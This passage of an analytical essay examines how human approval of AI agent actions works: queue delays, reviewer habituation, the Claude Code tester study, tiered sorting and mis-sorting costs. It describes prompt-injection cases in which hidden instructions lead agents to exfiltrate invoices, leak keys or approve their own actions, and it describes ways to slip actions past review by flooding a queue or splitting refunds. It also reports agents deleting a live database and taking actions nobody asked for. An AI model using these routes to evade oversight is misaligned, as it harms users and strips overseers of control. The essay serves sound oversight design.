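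The wait depends on both the average length of reviews and how much their length varies. Suppose a new tool lets the reviewer decide 99 requests out of 100 in 20 seconds, but the other one takes ten minutes. The average review falls from 30 seconds to 26, yet the average wait rises from 2.5 minutes to 3.3, because other requests have to wait for the long review to finish. *Queue & AI* finds this pattern when AI does the first draft. People spend less time per task on average, but the rare failures need long corrections, which can slow down the workflow.

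Delays also add up within a job. If an agent needs 40 actions in sequence, a 3-minute delay on each adds two hours. Under the tiered standard, if four of the 40 go to review, the waits add 24 minutes. A stalled agent proposes no new actions, so the backlog may stay shorter than the formula predicts, but the agent sits idle while it waits.

Letting the agent do something else can reduce the stalling. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the held call, gives the agent a reference number, and notifies it when the reviewer decides. The agent can work on other tasks or tell the user about the wait. This helps only if some of the remaining work doesn't depend on the held action. The system restores the saved call exactly as the agent wrote it, which could be a problem if the account or file has changed since then.

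Paused agents use computing capacity too. In *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, Choi and Joshi (2026) tested keeping paused agents' working state in the memory of the processors that run the model. With 72 paused agents, this reduced throughput for other requests by 41%. Discarding the state meant that an agent took about 0.7 seconds to restart instead of 0.07, which hardly matters after a long wait. The tests of storage policies used synthetic waits averaging 30 minutes, a figure Choi and Joshi chose after looking at research on email replies and on reviews of agent-written code. The study did not measure how long real approvals take.

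If a reviewer with other work to do takes about 30 minutes to respond, however short the queue is, the strict standard delays every action by about 30 minutes. The tiered standard delays only one action in ten, so the average delay across all actions is about 3 minutes. Hiring more reviewers would help little unless some of them did nothing but watch the queue.

### When nobody answers in time

An organisation can put a time limit on requests, but then it has to choose what happens when the limit runs out.

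Approving by default removes the check when the queue is longest. Suppose that in the simple model a request goes through if the reviewer has not started on it within ten minutes. At 115 requests an hour, only about 3% go through this way, because each one that does shortens the queue for the rest. But the reviewer can decide at most 120 an hour, so when more arrive, the excess goes through unchecked. That is about one request in five at 150 an hour, and about half at 240. Anyone who controlled an agent could therefore easily get requests past the reviewer by flooding the queue and waiting.

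*SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for controlling agents, requires each rule that sends an action to a person to state a reversibility window. If the queue is too slow for that window, the system blocks the action. This is a sensible default for deletions, but refusals can also do harm, just as a hard stop in a hospital's ordering software can delay a drug that a patient needs. The better default is whichever outcome staff could reverse more easily later, so a request to lock out a possible intruder should go through when time runs out. Refusals may also add to reviewers' load if agents ask again.

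It is better to stop the queue from getting that long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and tier, and tracking how long requests have been waiting. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that capping the hours of review alone protects the reviewers but does not limit the backlog. With 240 requests in the queue and a cap of 120 an hour, a new request waits two hours, and the wait grows every day if arrivals stay above the cap.

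### Evidence from software delivery

Software companies have long required approval before new code goes live, and DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed people in the industry about it for years. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) drew on almost 1,000 responses and sorted respondents into four groups by how often they released code, how long a change took to go live, how often changes caused failures, and how quickly they restored service. A change typically took between one and six months to go live in the lowest-performing group and less than a day in the highest.

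Respondents whose organisations required formal approval from outside the team, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow teams down and lead them to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches are riskier.

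This is fairly weak evidence about cause and effect. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached people who already knew the practices it studies. DORA's *Survey Questions* show that respondents reported their own approval rules, for example by rating whether a senior manager had to approve all significant changes. Everyone answered at a single point in time. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If so, failures and approvals would occur together even if approvals did no harm. For the same reason, approvals might prevent some failures without this showing in the survey results.

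The finding also concerns who approves changes more than how many actions need approval. DORA recommends a light, uniform standard in which a teammate reviews every change, backed by automated tests. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, adds a second tier by advising that high-risk changes be flagged for extra scrutiny. It lists "treating all changes equally" among the common pitfalls because reviewers then lack time for the changes that need concentration.

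A more recent study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), used records instead of a survey. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging it adds them to the main code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

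By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice the load. In the simple model, anyone who was busy more than half the time before would now have an endless queue. Instead, people reviewed less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

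The delays follow the same pattern. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved change to the merge. The cut-off for the slowest tenth peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that got a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Careful reviews had not returned to their old speed by 2026, and the overall figure improved because more changes skipped them. Pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

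The company started with a nearly uniform standard and drifted into something like a tiered one under pressure from the review queue. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. They did not classify changes by how hard they were to undo, so it is unclear whether the ones that skipped review were easy to reverse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet, and one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools may not be typical.

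Public code shows a weaker version of the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8 points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect a few prolific people more than a general habit. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

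## What human reviewers catch when they are asked about everything

The running example assumed that a reviewer who reads 100 requests an hour stops half of the wrong ones. Evidence on people in that position suggests that the real share is lower. With so many requests to check, reviewers stop reading the ones that look familiar, have less time for each, and tend to miss things that rarely appear.

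### Familiar prompts and little time

People respond less and less to a frequent signal that rarely matters. Psychologists call this habituation, and it is a common explanation for why doctors dismiss so many drug alerts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found signs of it among software practitioners who use AI agents. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. One interviewee worried about the requests at first but "stopped caring" after enough similar ones. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default.

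Several interviewees also said they were short of time. One, who had three hours left to deliver some work, planned to read none of what the agent generated. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

A reviewer who handles 100 requests an hour has at most 36 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a command, but probably not enough to find out what an access token can do or where the backups are. Those were the two facts that mattered in the PocketOS deletion, and neither was visible in the command.

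The best defence of asking about everything is probably that reviewers could cope with the volume by rationing their attention. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they really do, a strict uniform standard works like a tiered one in practice, and the many routine requests do little harm to the review of the requests that matter most.

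But the survey recorded what people believe about their habits. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Reviewers also have to notice that a request is dangerous before they can slow down for it, and they may not notice if they are skimming.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

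In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A result like this could arise because people become worse at telling a tool from other objects, or because they want more evidence before they say "yes, there is one". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. Rarity made people much more reluctant to say yes, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other things. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers also look at fewer objects in each image and answer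 "nothing there" faster when targets are rare.

In an approval queue, then, a reviewer who has just seen 200 harmless deletions will want a more glaring problem before she refuses the next one. In a way she is right, because when almost every request is fine, a doubtful one is probably fine too. Her habit is a problem only because approving a bad deletion costs $20,000 in the running example, while refusing a good one might waste ten minutes of somebody's time.

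Radiologists also miss more cancers on mammograms when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers.

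The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so none of the 15 was impossible to see. The comparison is imperfect because the first readings took place in a clinic and the later ones in a laboratory, where everyone knew it was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they think the patient is real.

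Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found a similar result in airport security. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, they tested new screeners on X-ray images of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners checked five sets of bags, and guns, knives and bombs were rare in all but the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

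Studies of professionals disagree about the effect of rarity. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by David Gur's group in which rarity did not change radiologists' overall accuracy, although a later analysis of the same data found a shift in their confidence. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Rarity made the experts more reluctant to report one when they learned after each answer whether they had been right, but not when they got no feedback. The effect was also larger across the pooled studies when people got feedback after every answer, so experiments that give such feedback may overstate the effect at work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

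A reviewer in an approval queue may never learn that she approved something she should have rejected, so the effect there could be smaller than the difference between 7% and 30%. But radiologists also don't learn straight away whether a mammogram they judged clear really was, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

The rarity of errors in the running example is extreme. Agents propose a wrong irreversible action once every 50 hours, and by then a reviewer who checks everything has seen 5,000 requests. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied targets nearly that scarce, using data from a baggage-screening game. Players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. (An approval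 request is text, and nobody has to find a gun behind a hairdryer, so these percentages do not carry over directly.)

A tiered standard helps only somewhat with this. If the reviewer sees ten requests an hour instead of 100, a wrong irreversible action is one request in 500 instead of one in 5,000, but she still goes 50 hours between them. Sorting requests by how much harm an error would do concentrates the most harmful mistakes, but mistakes will be common among the requests she sees only if the rule also sorts by how likely an action is to be wrong.

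Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are slips by people who answer too fast, and that these misses disappear if people can take back their last answer. If so, giving reviewers a few seconds to cancel an approval would be an easy fix. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was occasional bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. The bursts also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if they simply made people readier to say yes.

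### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that most individual and small-team users of Claude Code would no longer have to approve each action by default. Instead, an automated classifier would decide, blocking actions it classified as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change, including an experiment on how well people review these actions.

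Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

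Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column gives little reason to expect a person to catch what the software misses. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands that it blocked. The two checks therefore tended to miss the same commands, and putting these testers behind the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

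Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like habituation, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had reached 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized the timing of the swap.

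There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change to it. The commands were of the kind that Anthropic's classifier is meant to block. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command in a test environment could do no harm. They were also less able to notice what was out of place than they would have been in their own projects. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

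Anthropic's study also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests that the classifier does not stop work constantly, but nobody has said how many of those blocks were mistakes.

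For these reasons, 89% and 14% are poor estimates of how the two would compare in an ordinary office, but the low human figure is harder to dismiss. With 1,053 testers, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way. For people's true catch rate to be 50%, as in the running example, the test conditions would have to have lowered it by more than two-thirds.

### What people do with their own projects

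Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and interprets this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the approval rate alone is not enough to tell. If 1% of requests were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A reviewer who approved 97% would be refusing three times as many requests as there were errors, and could be catching every error or none.

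Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, so the same people do push back on some things. But rejecting a plan often just means wanting the work done differently, which doesn't require recognizing a danger. Plans are also written for people to read, unlike shell commands.

Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. An increase from 93% to 97% could mean that people became more careless, that the agent got better, or that it started asking about different things. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since some reflect only fatigue or a deadline. A system that used those approvals to decide when to stop asking would be responding to those pressures rather than to what its users want.

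Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A strict standard that users can switch off tends to become a lenient one, and users then catch no errors in the actions they are no longer asked to approve.

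Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model review sessions that its safety systems had flagged and grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

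This is closer to what an organisation wants to know than a test with planted commands, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on something risky. The rate among flagged sessions also depends on what gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions from one group, that group would look safer than it was.

At the end of the announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is a tiered standard, with human review as the strictest tier. It makes sense only if people who rarely have to approve anything review actions much better than the testers did.

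### Fewer prompts and weaker protection

Yan's experiment with standing rules gives some reason to doubt that. Seven of its 18 simulated actions were overreach: they went beyond the task the user had set, such as by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of people was asked to approve every action, a second wrote rules, and a third saw only the ten actions that a language model had passed on to them, which included all seven overreach actions.

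| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Approval rate when asked about overreach** | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| **Total time, including writing rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules in advance got 39% fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action, but they also blocked less overreach. The share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for which actions they saw and in what order. They did not reliably save time, because they had to write the rules first.

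Overreach actions got through mainly because people approved them when prompted, not because a rule had allowed them in advance. When a rule settled the matter in advance, it blocked 31 overreach actions and let 15 through. But people had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. In this group, "ask" was less cautious than its place between "allow" and "never" suggests, because it only postponed the decision and people usually approved the action later.

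Some of the high approval rate could be due to who was still being asked. People who had banned all access to private data never saw the prompt about private messages, which left the more permissive people to answer it. But this can't explain all of the high rate. For spending money, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask", and 19 of them approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four had all refused it, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% among people who approved every action.

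Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want the agent to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone had said "never" to an overreach action and a rule of "ask" later brought it to them for approval. They approved it in 24 of those cases. People had not simply discovered that they were more relaxed than they had thought, but the experiment cannot show why they approved. Perhaps people who had written rules took each prompt as proof that their rules were working, and relaxed. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so those with the weakest protection were unaware that it was weaker.

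Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later and separately, which could have skewed the comparison. But the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the people randomly assigned at the start. The money and messages were imaginary, and most participants would have had more reason to refuse a real $25 charge to their own card.

So is it wrong to claim that fewer prompts mean better review? As a general rule, yes. Yan cut the number of prompts by about two-fifths and the catch rate fell. The group with the model screening is telling as well. Seven of their ten prompts were overreach, so errors were anything but rare, and they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt compared with eight in the group that approved everything. They still blocked no more. (The difference between 54% and 60% is small enough, with groups of this size, to be chance.)

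But the experiment hardly tests what happens at high volume. The people asked to approve everything answered 18 prompts in under two and a half minutes, too few for much habituation, and 39% of what they saw was overreach. Anthropic's testers began to look very poor at catching a bad command when it was one of around 50 prompts. The two studies are compatible if high volume makes reviewers worse over a full working day, and if shortening an already short list doesn't help them.

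People miss most dangerous commands even when they have seen few prompts. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, stopped it only about 17% of the time. If these testers are typical, reducing the number of prompts might raise a catch rate from 5% to 17%, but any further gain would require other changes. Reviewers might do better if they had several minutes for each request, if reviewing were their actual job, or if the prompt included the information they needed. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether the action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings for actions that can't, but none of these studies tested that.

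### The running example with worse reviewers

Suppose the reviewer who checks all 100 actions an hour has a catch rate of 15%, close to the testers' 13.6%. Under the tiered standard, she sees ten requests an hour, two of them irreversible, and spends three minutes on each. Suppose this raises her catch rate to 60%. That figure is an assumption, because no study has measured reviewers under exactly these conditions. The last column shows the results if having more time and fewer requests doesn't change her catch rate.

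| Cost per hour | Everything checked, 15% caught | Tiered, 60% caught | Tiered, 15% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviews** | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| **Routine errors** | $41.65 | $46.60 | $48.40 |
| **Irreversible errors** | $340 | $160 | $340 |
| **Total** | $431.65 | $236.60 | $418.40 |

With these catch rates, the tiered standard costs about $237 an hour and the strict one about $432, a difference of $195. If both designs used 30-second checks with a 50% catch rate, the saving would be only $22.50. Almost all of the new saving comes from the reviewer stopping more irreversible errors.

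Reviewing every action, as the strict standard requires, costs $432 an hour here, only $17 less than the $449 cost of checking nothing. If each review also causes 50 cents' worth of delay, the total rises to about $482, and the organisation would be better off with no reviewer.

If the tiered catch rate stays at 15%, the advantage of tiers shrinks to $13 an hour. The three-minute reviews would then work no better than 30-second ones, so the organisation could go back to quick reviews of the same ten requests and cut the total to about $393. Under the tiered standard, each ten percentage points of catch rate is worth about $40 an hour, so how well the reviewer checks those ten requests matters far more than how many reviews the organisation saves.

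Checking everything can also cost slightly less than the tiered standard, before counting delay. This happens if the reviewer catches the same share of errors under both designs and that share is above about 44%, because checking everything also stops routine errors that the tiered standard lets through. An organisation whose reviewers catch half of all errors at full volume should expect little benefit from tiers unless those reviewers catch a larger share on the shorter queue.

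Testing reviewers with known cases can show how many bad requests they catch. Evans and colleagues suggest slipping such cases into radiologists' ordinary work as a routine audit. This is easier in an approval queue, because a fake request can be harmless whatever the reviewer decides. About 40 planted requests would be enough to tell a catch rate of 15% from one of 50%. Planting requests is mainly a way to measure reviewers and may not improve their performance much. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image.

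## How actions are sorted into tiers, and what mis-sorting costs

The running example assumes that both irreversible actions each hour reach the reviewer, but some rule first has to pick them out of the hundred. If the rule misses one, nobody reviews it, so the reviewer's catch rate makes no difference.

### What to sort by

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how freely AI systems may act in software security work: severity, reversibility, time, verifiability and exposure to attackers. The table adds a sixth, reach, and relates each criterion to the threshold formula, p* = c / (d × L).

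| Criterion | What to ask about the action | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | How bad is the harm if it is wrong? | More severe harm raises L |
| **Reversibility** | Can anyone undo it, and how quickly? | An easy undo lowers L |
| **Reach** | Does it affect people or systems outside the organisation? | Outside effects usually raise L, because outsiders have to help with the undo |
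| **Time** | Will the chance to act pass before a person can review it? | Urgency raises c |
| **Verifiability** | Can something other than the agent test the result? | A cheap, reliable test can replace the reviewer |
| **Exposure to attackers** | Could an outsider have influenced what the agent read? | Exposure raises p |

Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight. Under the proposed rules, software may act alone only if the action does little harm, quickly undoes itself, has an independent test, and is out of attackers' reach. Removing duplicate security alerts qualifies. A person must approve each action that is severe or hard to undo, provided there is time. Urgent actions, such as placing a self-expiring block on a suspicious source, can run within limits that a person sets in advance. Only people may change the limits.

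The criteria can conflict. Under Ghanem's rules, a harmless email that nobody can unsend could qualify for both a level that requires approval and one that doesn't. Ghanem also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" or "low", and offers no data on how well the rules sort real actions.

### Why the type of action is not enough

The simplest sorting rule is a fixed list of action types. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with a notification to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The organisation writes the tiers as policies, and a gateway enforces them before the agent's call runs.

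A list puts the same action in the same tier every time, and staff can read it before anything goes wrong. A malicious web page can't change the result, as it might if a language model did the sorting. But a list that sorts actions only by type will put some in the wrong tier.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a command to delete all the .tmp files in a project. In most projects these files are leftovers, but if a program keeps unsaved work in them, the command destroys that work. The command is the same in both cases, so the sorting rule has to take the project into account.

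Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work. A rule allowing the agent to write to the database would have been reasonable if it could have reached only a test copy. Ghanem's tiers therefore take account of the target. Software may attack an isolated replica of a system within preset limits, but needs approval for each attack on the live system. It may disconnect a live server without approval only if someone has tested the automatic restoration.

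A better list would therefore sort each action by what it does, what it acts on and how it can be undone. "Delete a file" could go in the light tier if a backup from the last hour exists and in the strict tier otherwise. The gate then has to check whether the backup exists, and the list grows quickly as people add conditions.

The alternative is to have software estimate p × L for each action as it comes up. This fits the threshold formula best and can account for circumstances that no list mentions. But the estimate usually comes from a language model, which can misjudge the situation or be misled by the same malicious text as the agent. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found none that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Claude Code, one of those products, has since moved closer to doing so by making Anthropic's classifier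 the default for most individual users.

### Magentic-UI's three groups

A mixed scheme uses a list for the clear cases and a model for the rest. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a Microsoft research prototype, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files for its user.

The developer labels each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking, because scrolling never is. Clicking a button is labeled maybe, because one click might open a menu and another might pay for an order. For actions with this label, a language model reads the proposed action and the task history and decides whether the user needs to approve the action.

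The model's instructions cover several of the criteria above. The model should require approval if an action could affect someone's safety or security, could be hard to undo, could affect data, privacy or the state of a system, or could significantly affect other people. Any one of these is enough, and the model should also require approval when it is unsure.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. This was reasonable, since the item can be removed. Two others thought the number of approvals was about right, and two preferred more than were strictly needed. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions.

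The team also tried 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions to leak passwords or keys. None succeeded against the default configuration, but this is weak evidence that the sorting worked, because the system had other protections. In three scenarios, for example, the agent asked permission to read a private file, but the file was outside its sandbox, so the read would have failed even with approval. When the team switched the protections off, the agent followed hidden instructions to leak private keys, and even to log into its own interface and approve its own actions.

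Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often the model let an irreversible action through without requiring approval. An organisation would need this figure to compare the scheme with a uniform standard.

### How much mis-sorting a tiered standard can tolerate

Let dU be the catch rate for irreversible actions under a uniform standard, which checks every action. Let dT be the catch rate under a tiered standard, counting only the irreversible actions that reach the reviewer. Let m be the share of irreversible actions that the sorting rule mistakenly puts in the unchecked tier.

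The uniform standard stops a share dU of the wrong irreversible actions. The tiered standard stops none of the mis-sorted ones and a share dT of the others, which is (1 − m) × dT overall. It therefore stops more when

(1 − m) × dT > dU

which rearranges to

m < 1 − dU / dT

In the running example, reviewers catch 15% of errors under the uniform standard and 60% under the tiered one, so the limit on mis-sorting is 1 − 0.15/0.6, or 75%. The tiered standard would still stop more errors even if the sorting rule missed nearly three-quarters of the irreversible actions. If reviewers catch 50% when they check everything, the limit falls to 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about 17%. If the catch rates are equal, the limit is zero, and any mis-sorting makes the tiered standard stop fewer errors than the uniform one.

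Counting all the costs in the example, not just those of irreversible errors, changes these limits only slightly. Each ten percentage points of mis-sorting adds about $24 an hour to the cost of irreversible errors. The tiered standard remains cheaper until m is a little over 80% in the first case and about 16% in the second.

How high m is in practice is mostly unknown. Wang and colleagues cite one related figure, for AgentSpec, a system in which a language model writes safety rules for agents. Its recall was 70.96%, meaning that it missed nearly 30% of the rules that were needed. If a sorting rule missed the same share of irreversible actions, a tiered standard would easily win in the first case and lose in the second. (A missing rule may cover many actions or hardly any, so the two shares could differ widely.)

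The formula also assumes that mis-sorted actions are no more likely to be wrong than the others, but they may well be, because if nobody realised that an action was irreversible, the agent proposing it probably didn't either. Suppose the rule mis-sorts 10% of irreversible actions, and these are three times as likely to be wrong as the rest. They then account for 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the wrong irreversible actions, which is above the 17% limit even though 10% is below it. So m should be the share of expected losses that comes from mis-sorted actions, not the share of actions that are mis-sorted.

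The opposite mistake, sending routine actions to the strict tier, takes up reviewers' time. The reviewer in the example has room for fewer than 18 routine actions an hour. An instruction to ask when unsure, like Magentic-UI's, lowers m but uses up that room.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Sorting can also fail when every action is in the right tier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is forbidden only because the agent copied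 the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

A tiered standard might well send this request to a person, since it goes outside the organisation. That person then needs to know where the file came from. Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show reviewers this information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, making 960 decisions in total. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were unsafe only in light of earlier steps.

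| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

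Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. After adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it might be no better. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

The analysis was exploratory, and people who know that half of the requests may be attacks are probably more suspicious than a reviewer who rarely sees one. But the times are a problem for a strict uniform standard, because reading and judging the log took a median of 38.6 seconds, and a reviewer who handles 100 requests an hour has only 36 seconds for each.

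A sorting rule also needs to account for an agent's earlier actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and traces which files the agent used to make each new file. It flagged 69 of 80 test cases in which the violation depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when it had no running record of those steps. The 80 cases were scripted variations on 16 scenarios, so the exact rates could be quite different elsewhere. A gate that sorts each call in isolation has much the same limitation as the monitor without its record, and would miss an agent that deletes a backup and then the original.

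### Splitting a large action into small ones

People sometimes exploit the same weakness deliberately. If refunds under $20 need no approval, someone can pay out $57 as three refunds of $19. An agent might do this without intending to deceive anyone, if the gate holds its first request and the agent looks for another way to finish the job.

Public purchasing offers the best data on how people behave around a limit. US federal agencies buying above a certain value must normally draw up an evaluation plan, score the bids formally and negotiate with the best bidders, and losing firms can protest. Below that value, an officer can work from informal quotes. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2019) studied contracts from 2006 to 2016, during which the limit rose from $100,000 to $150,000. Before the change, contracts piled up just below $100,000 and dropped off sharply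 above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Afterwards, the bunching moved to just below $150,000.

Splitting contracts, which federal rules forbid, would produce bunching, but Carril argues that most of the bunching he found has another cause. It is almost the same among offices that signed only one contract with a given firm in a year, and among those that bought a given product only once. If offices had been splitting contracts to stay under $100,000, raising the limit should also have reduced the number of contracts, but the number rose. Carril estimates that the higher limit added more than 4,000 contracts a year, or 7.5% of those between $50,000 and $300,000, and $546 million in annual spending, or 9.1%.

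So officers had been trimming some purchases to fit under the limit and abandoning others. An approval log records neither, because neither leads to a request. An organisation that counts only approval requests will therefore underestimate the burden its limit imposes.

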